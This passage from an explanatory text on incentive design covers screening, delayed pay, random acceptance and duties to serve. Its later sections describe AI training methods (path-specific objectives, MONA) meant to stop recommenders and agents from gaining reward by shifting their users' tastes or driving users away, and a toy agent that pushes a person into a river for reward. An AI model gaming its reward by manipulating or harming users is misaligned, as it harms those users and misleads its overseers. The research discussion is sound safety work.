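The method relies on the *surrogate assumption*. Among people with the same early signs, the offer must make no further difference to their expected value. The link between early signs and value must also be the same for new customers as for earlier ones.

Both conditions can fail when an offer changes who signs up. Suppose 80 per cent of the subscription company's loyal customers and 60 per cent of its bargain-seekers are active in their first month. Among the 500 full-price customers, the 380 active ones are worth about 99 dollars each and the 120 inactive ones 75. The discount brings in 760 active customers and 340 inactive ones. Using the full-price values, the company would estimate that they are worth 100,500 dollars, or 67,500 after subtracting 30 dollars for each discount. Their actual value after the discount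 is 18,000 dollars. The company would conclude that the discount had raised its customers' total value from 46,500 to 67,500 dollars, when the discount had actually cut that value by more than half.

The prediction fails because most active customers used to be loyal, and now almost half are bargain-seekers. Sending the discount to a random group would not fix this, because active customers who took the discount would still differ from those who paid full price. The company needs early signs that distinguish loyal customers from bargain-seekers.

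The method worked well under more favourable conditions in a Californian job-training programme, where Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first six quarters predicted the programme's average effect over nine years. Short-run outcomes were much less informative in the JTPA programme, so an operator has to check in its own data whether they predict long-run effects.

Yang, Eckles, Dhillon and Aral (2023), in *Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes*, used the method to decide which *Boston Globe* subscribers should get discounts. A plan based on predicted revenue did about as well as one based on actual long-term revenue. Over three years, the approach earned the newspaper $4 million to $5 million more than its previous practice. Unlike offers to the public, these discounts could not change who was in the pool of candidates, because the newspaper chose among existing subscribers.

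An agent who knows which early signs of customer value are rewarded can also produce them directly. A marketer paid for first-month activity might run a prize draw for new subscribers who log in every day. The operator can reduce the temptation by holding back part of the fee until it knows the customers' actual value, but this brings back some of the delay that using early signs was meant to avoid.

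### Counting the people an agent refused or lost

A reference population, such as everyone eligible for a service, removes the reward for choosing people who will do well anyway. The operator counts the results of everyone in that population, including people the agent refused and people who left.

Under the usual measure, the training centre with one place and two applicants takes the one with a 90 per cent chance of work, who gains nothing from the course. If the operator counts both applicants, taking that person gives an expected 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 jobs. Taking the other, whose chance of work the course raises from 20 to 50 per cent, gives 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, so the centre now does best by choosing the person the course helps.

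The main drawback of scoring an agent on everyone eligible is that chance can affect the score more than the agent's work does. Suppose a centre trains 100 of 10,000 eligible people and raises their employment rate by 30 percentage points. The rate for the whole group rises by only 0.3 points, while chance alone typically moves it by about half a point. Staff whose pay depended on that rate would be paid largely for luck. The operator can use a narrower group, such as everyone who applied, but then the centre can improve its score by discouraging unpromising people from applying.

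The operator must also decide how to score people who leave. Suppose again that four of ten customers rate a service 3 and the rest rate it 8, an average of 6. If the four leave and the operator records them as zeros, the average drops to 4.8. But if they move to a rival that they rate 5, the average satisfaction of the original ten rises to 6.8. Scoring every departure as a failure would therefore reward the service for keeping people who would be better off elsewhere. To avoid this, the operator has to find the people who left and ask how satisfied they are now, and many will not answer.

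### Duties to serve and separate roles

Requiring an agent to accept everyone who applies stops it from openly refusing people, but doesn't restrict how it treats them afterward. Medicare Advantage plans have this duty, yet they raised copayments on services that unprofitable members needed.

A duty to serve everyone at one price can also drive away low-cost people, as happened when Ann left the four-person insurance pool. A government can prevent this by making everyone buy insurance. At a premium of 250 dollars, Ann would then pay 110 dollars more than the policy is worth to her and Ben would pay 10 dollars more than it is worth to him, while Cara would gain 90 dollars and Dan 190. The total gain is 160 dollars, compared with 40 when only Dan has insurance, but Ann pays for much of it.

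Separating recruitment from approval reduces the incentive to inflate risk ratings. The Indian loan officers who earned more for approving loans also gave applicants better ratings. If one team finds applicants and a second team, whose pay does not depend on volume, rates them, nobody profits directly from inflating a rating. The second team can still choose only among the people the first team attracted. If its pay depends on a low default rate, it will also turn away good borrowers who look risky. The bank has to pay for two teams, and it may lose what the recruiter learned from meeting the applicant, which is the kind of personal knowledge that gave Akerlof's village moneylenders their advantage.

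Hoffmann and colleagues find that compulsory delays in pay are more likely to backfire when different people recruit customers and check them, because the people who check customers were not earning bonuses for recruiting them.

### Random acceptance

A lender that accepts a few refused applicants at random can estimate how many of the people it refuses would repay. In the earlier example, the first bank approved 720 good borrowers and 30 bad ones, and refused 180 good applicants and 70 bad ones. If it lends 100 to each borrower at 20 per cent interest and bad borrowers repay nothing, it earns 11,400. If it also lends to a random tenth of the people it refused, it can expect 18 good borrowers and 7 bad ones. It would lose 340 on these loans, or about 3 per cent of its profit.

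Lending to 25 refused applicants chosen at random would give the bank an estimate of how many refused applicants would have repaid. The true share is 72 per cent, and the bank needs 83 per cent to break even, so it was right to refuse them as a group. But with only 25 loans, the estimate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The bank would have to repeat the exercise several times to be sure that refusing the group was right, and even more times to find out whether some kinds of refused applicants are worth accepting. A computer should draw the names, since an agent could otherwise give the "random" places to favourites.

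Some of the harm falls on the people accepted. The seven bad borrowers each end up with a debt they cannot pay and a worse credit record. In a clinic with too few places, admitting someone at random may take a place from somebody who needed it more.

Small random changes to the acceptance rule are a gentler version of the same idea. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) considers a college that admits a fixed number of students by a score. Applicants learn the rule and prepare for it, some more easily than others, so the cutoff rises. The students who clear the higher cutoff are not necessarily those who will benefit most. Sahoo and Wager vary the rule and the cutoff slightly for each applicant, and use the results to estimate which changes would improve outcomes once applicants have adapted. They tested this in simulations, one using survey data on American students,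 but not in a real admissions process.

### Training objectives that ignore a changed population

Designers can try to remove the incentive from learning systems during training. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) first choose a part of the environment, the *delicate state*, that the system should not use to increase its reward. Training then calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate state had developed the way it would under some default action. The action's other effects on the reward still count.

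Suppose the news site treats its mix of readers as the delicate state. In the earlier example, its recommender's measured accuracy rose from 70 to almost 77 per cent when half of the readers with varied tastes left. With a path-specific objective, training would in effect re-weight the results to the old mix, in which readers with varied tastes were half of the total, so measured accuracy would stay at 70 per cent. The system would gain nothing from the departures, but it would still gain from better predictions.

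The designers have to estimate what the delicate state would have been. They can simulate it under a policy they trust, assume a rule for how it normally changes, or freeze it at its starting value. Freezing it is the simplest option but becomes less realistic over time.

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three versions in the simulated recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. They protected users' tastes but not the mix of users, because they considered it fair for a system to win loyalty through good service. Tastes changed more slowly than under ordinary training, accuracy fell only slightly, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. The mix of users changed about as fast as under ordinary training. The experiment is evidence that the method can protect what designers choose to protect, but it did not test whether the method can protect the mix of users.

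Removing an incentive also does not prevent side effects. In the simulation, users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random. On the news site, a system with no incentive to drive away readers with varied tastes might still lose them by serving them badly, because it would also have no incentive to keep them.

The method also needs a causal model of how actions affect users, and some way to observe the delicate state. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method has to remove, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues describe context swapping as a restricted version of the same approach. In their test, context swapping slowed the change in tastes at first but led to more change in the end.

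The operator gets a lower measured reward. In one example, an agent can earn 10 points by pushing a person into a river and taking a shortcut to an ice cream, or 1 point by walking the long way round. When the person's position is the delicate state, the agent takes the long way.

A later method, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), does not require specifying a delicate state. It rewards a system only for its current step, and the reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. The system gains nothing from a later change in its users unless the overseer approved of the step that caused it. However, the system may miss good long-term plans that the overseer does not recognize. An outer loop, such as keeping whichever version has the best figures each month, could also restore the incentive to change its users.

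### Matching measures to blind spots

These measures address different gaps in what an operator knows, so an operator may need several. For example, a lender might use collateral to sort its applicants and random acceptance to check whom it is turning away.

| Blind spot | Measures that address it | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can observe people's types in advance | Deposits, minimum contracts, deductibles, collateral | Reliable people without cash lose access |
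| The harm appears after the agent collects the reward | Delayed pay, clawbacks, predicted long-term value | Agents aim for the cutoff date or the early signs |
| The reward ignores what a customer costs | A share of total value after costs | The agent waits longer and bears more risk |
| The reward leaves out people who left or whom the agent refused | A reference population | Chance can hide a small service's effect |
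| The agent refuses people who need the service | A duty to accept all comers | Agents can still discourage people, and low-cost customers may pay more |
| The agent rates the people it recruits | Separate teams for recruitment and approval | The recruiters still decide who applies |
| The operator never sees how refused applicants would have done | Random acceptance | Some of those accepted come to harm |
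| A learning system gains from having easier users | Path-specific objectives, context swapping | Users may still leave as a side effect |
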